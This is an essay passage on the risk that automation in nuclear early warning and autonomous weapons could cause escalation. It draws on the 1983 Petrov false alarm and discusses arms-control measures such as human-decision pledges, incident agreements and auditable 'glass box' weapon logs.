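The Soviet false alarm of 1983 is the closest thing to a test of these arguments. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people, and it feared retaliation, as Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None*. Just after midnight, the Soviet satellite warning system, Oko, reported one American missile launch, and soon four more, to the bunker where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty.

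Petrov told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He later explained that a real attack would have involved far more than five missiles, that the system was new and he did not trust it, and that ground radars showed nothing. The satellites had probably registered sunlight reflecting off high clouds as missile launches.

The case supports keeping people involved, since software that launched on the satellites' report alone would have started a nuclear war. It is less clear that Petrov alone prevented one, because his job was to report, and his superiors might also have doubted the alarm. The case also does not show that people usually get such decisions right, because a false alarm that led to nuclear war would probably have left nobody to study it.

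Faster combat could take away the time Petrov had to think. A missile from the United States would have taken about half an hour to arrive, so he could spend several minutes considering the alarm. But faster software could also help, as Horowitz suggests, because checking the alarm more quickly would leave leaders more time to decide before the missile arrived.

The other was a second source of information, the ground radars. If someone had been jamming them that night, he could not have treated the absence of missiles on radar as evidence of a false alarm. He would have had only the satellites and his own doubts about them. Jamming a warning radar during a crisis may therefore be more dangerous than adding AI to the warning system.

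The case also fits Horowitz's point about retaliation. Soviet leaders in the early 1980s feared that an American strike might kill them before they could respond. Their engineers built Perimeter, a partly automatic system that could pass launch authority to a few officers if it detected a nuclear attack and could not reach the high command. Accounts of how it worked differ. Perimeter added a risk of machine error, but it may have reduced the pressure to launch on warning, because leaders who were sure of retaliation after their deaths had less need to act on an uncertain alarm.

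### What rivals could agree on

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have now made some such commitment, according to Jensen and colleagues. The exceptions are Israel and North Korea.

Such promises are easy to make, because they commit leaders to something most of them want anyway. They may still be useful if they discourage a later government from changing its mind. But the American-Chinese statement includes no way to verify compliance, and it leaves out most of the routes to escalation described above. A person could still make the final decision based on an AI's false warning, or after automated jamming had blinded the radars that would have shown the warning was false.

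An agreement on incidents between autonomous systems would address more of the problem. Horowitz suggests modelling it on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for warships operating near each other. He credits that agreement with mildly reducing the risk of accidental conflict. A new version could require each side to tell the other where it was deploying autonomous systems and to quickly report any malfunction. The other side would still have to believe the explanation, which is harder with software than with a damaged ship. Horowitz expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime.

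In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of signs of interference with their missile warning systems if it could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement between the United States and China would give an officer whose radar went blank a way to ask whether the other side had jammed it. The other government might lie, but if it had jammed the radar by mistake, it would have good reason to admit it.

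Limiting speed is much harder. Two countries could agree that their weapons must wait several seconds before firing, but the delay would be a software setting. Altmann and Sauer point out that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside. No government would let a rival inspect the code, and even if one did, it could change the code minutes after the inspectors left.

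A rival can measure some delays without an inspection. If its radar changes frequency, the rival can time how long a jammer takes to follow. But the jammer may have a slow mode for peacetime and a fast one for war, and the rival would see only the slow mode before a war.

Altmann and Sauer propose checking afterwards whether countries followed the rules. Every weapon would carry a "glass box" that recorded what its sensors detected and what commands passed between it and its operators. If one country suspected another of breaking the rules, it could ask for the encrypted record to be sent to an international body. Investigators could then check whether a person had approved a strike and how long they had taken, provided nobody had tampered with the record. The records might deter cheating in small clashes, where both governments expect to face questions later. They would be little help to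 a government that expected to lose a major war in its first hour, because an investigation could not undo the defeat.

Governments can take some precautions without an agreement. Experts who took part in a tabletop game run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States should set safety rules for its unmanned vehicles even if China refuses to join, Breaking Defense reports. A military could also require a person's approval before automated jamming leads to a missile launch, and use separate satellites for nuclear warning and conventional targeting. Waiting for approval would take seconds or minutes in battle, while separate satellites would be very expensive but cause no delay.
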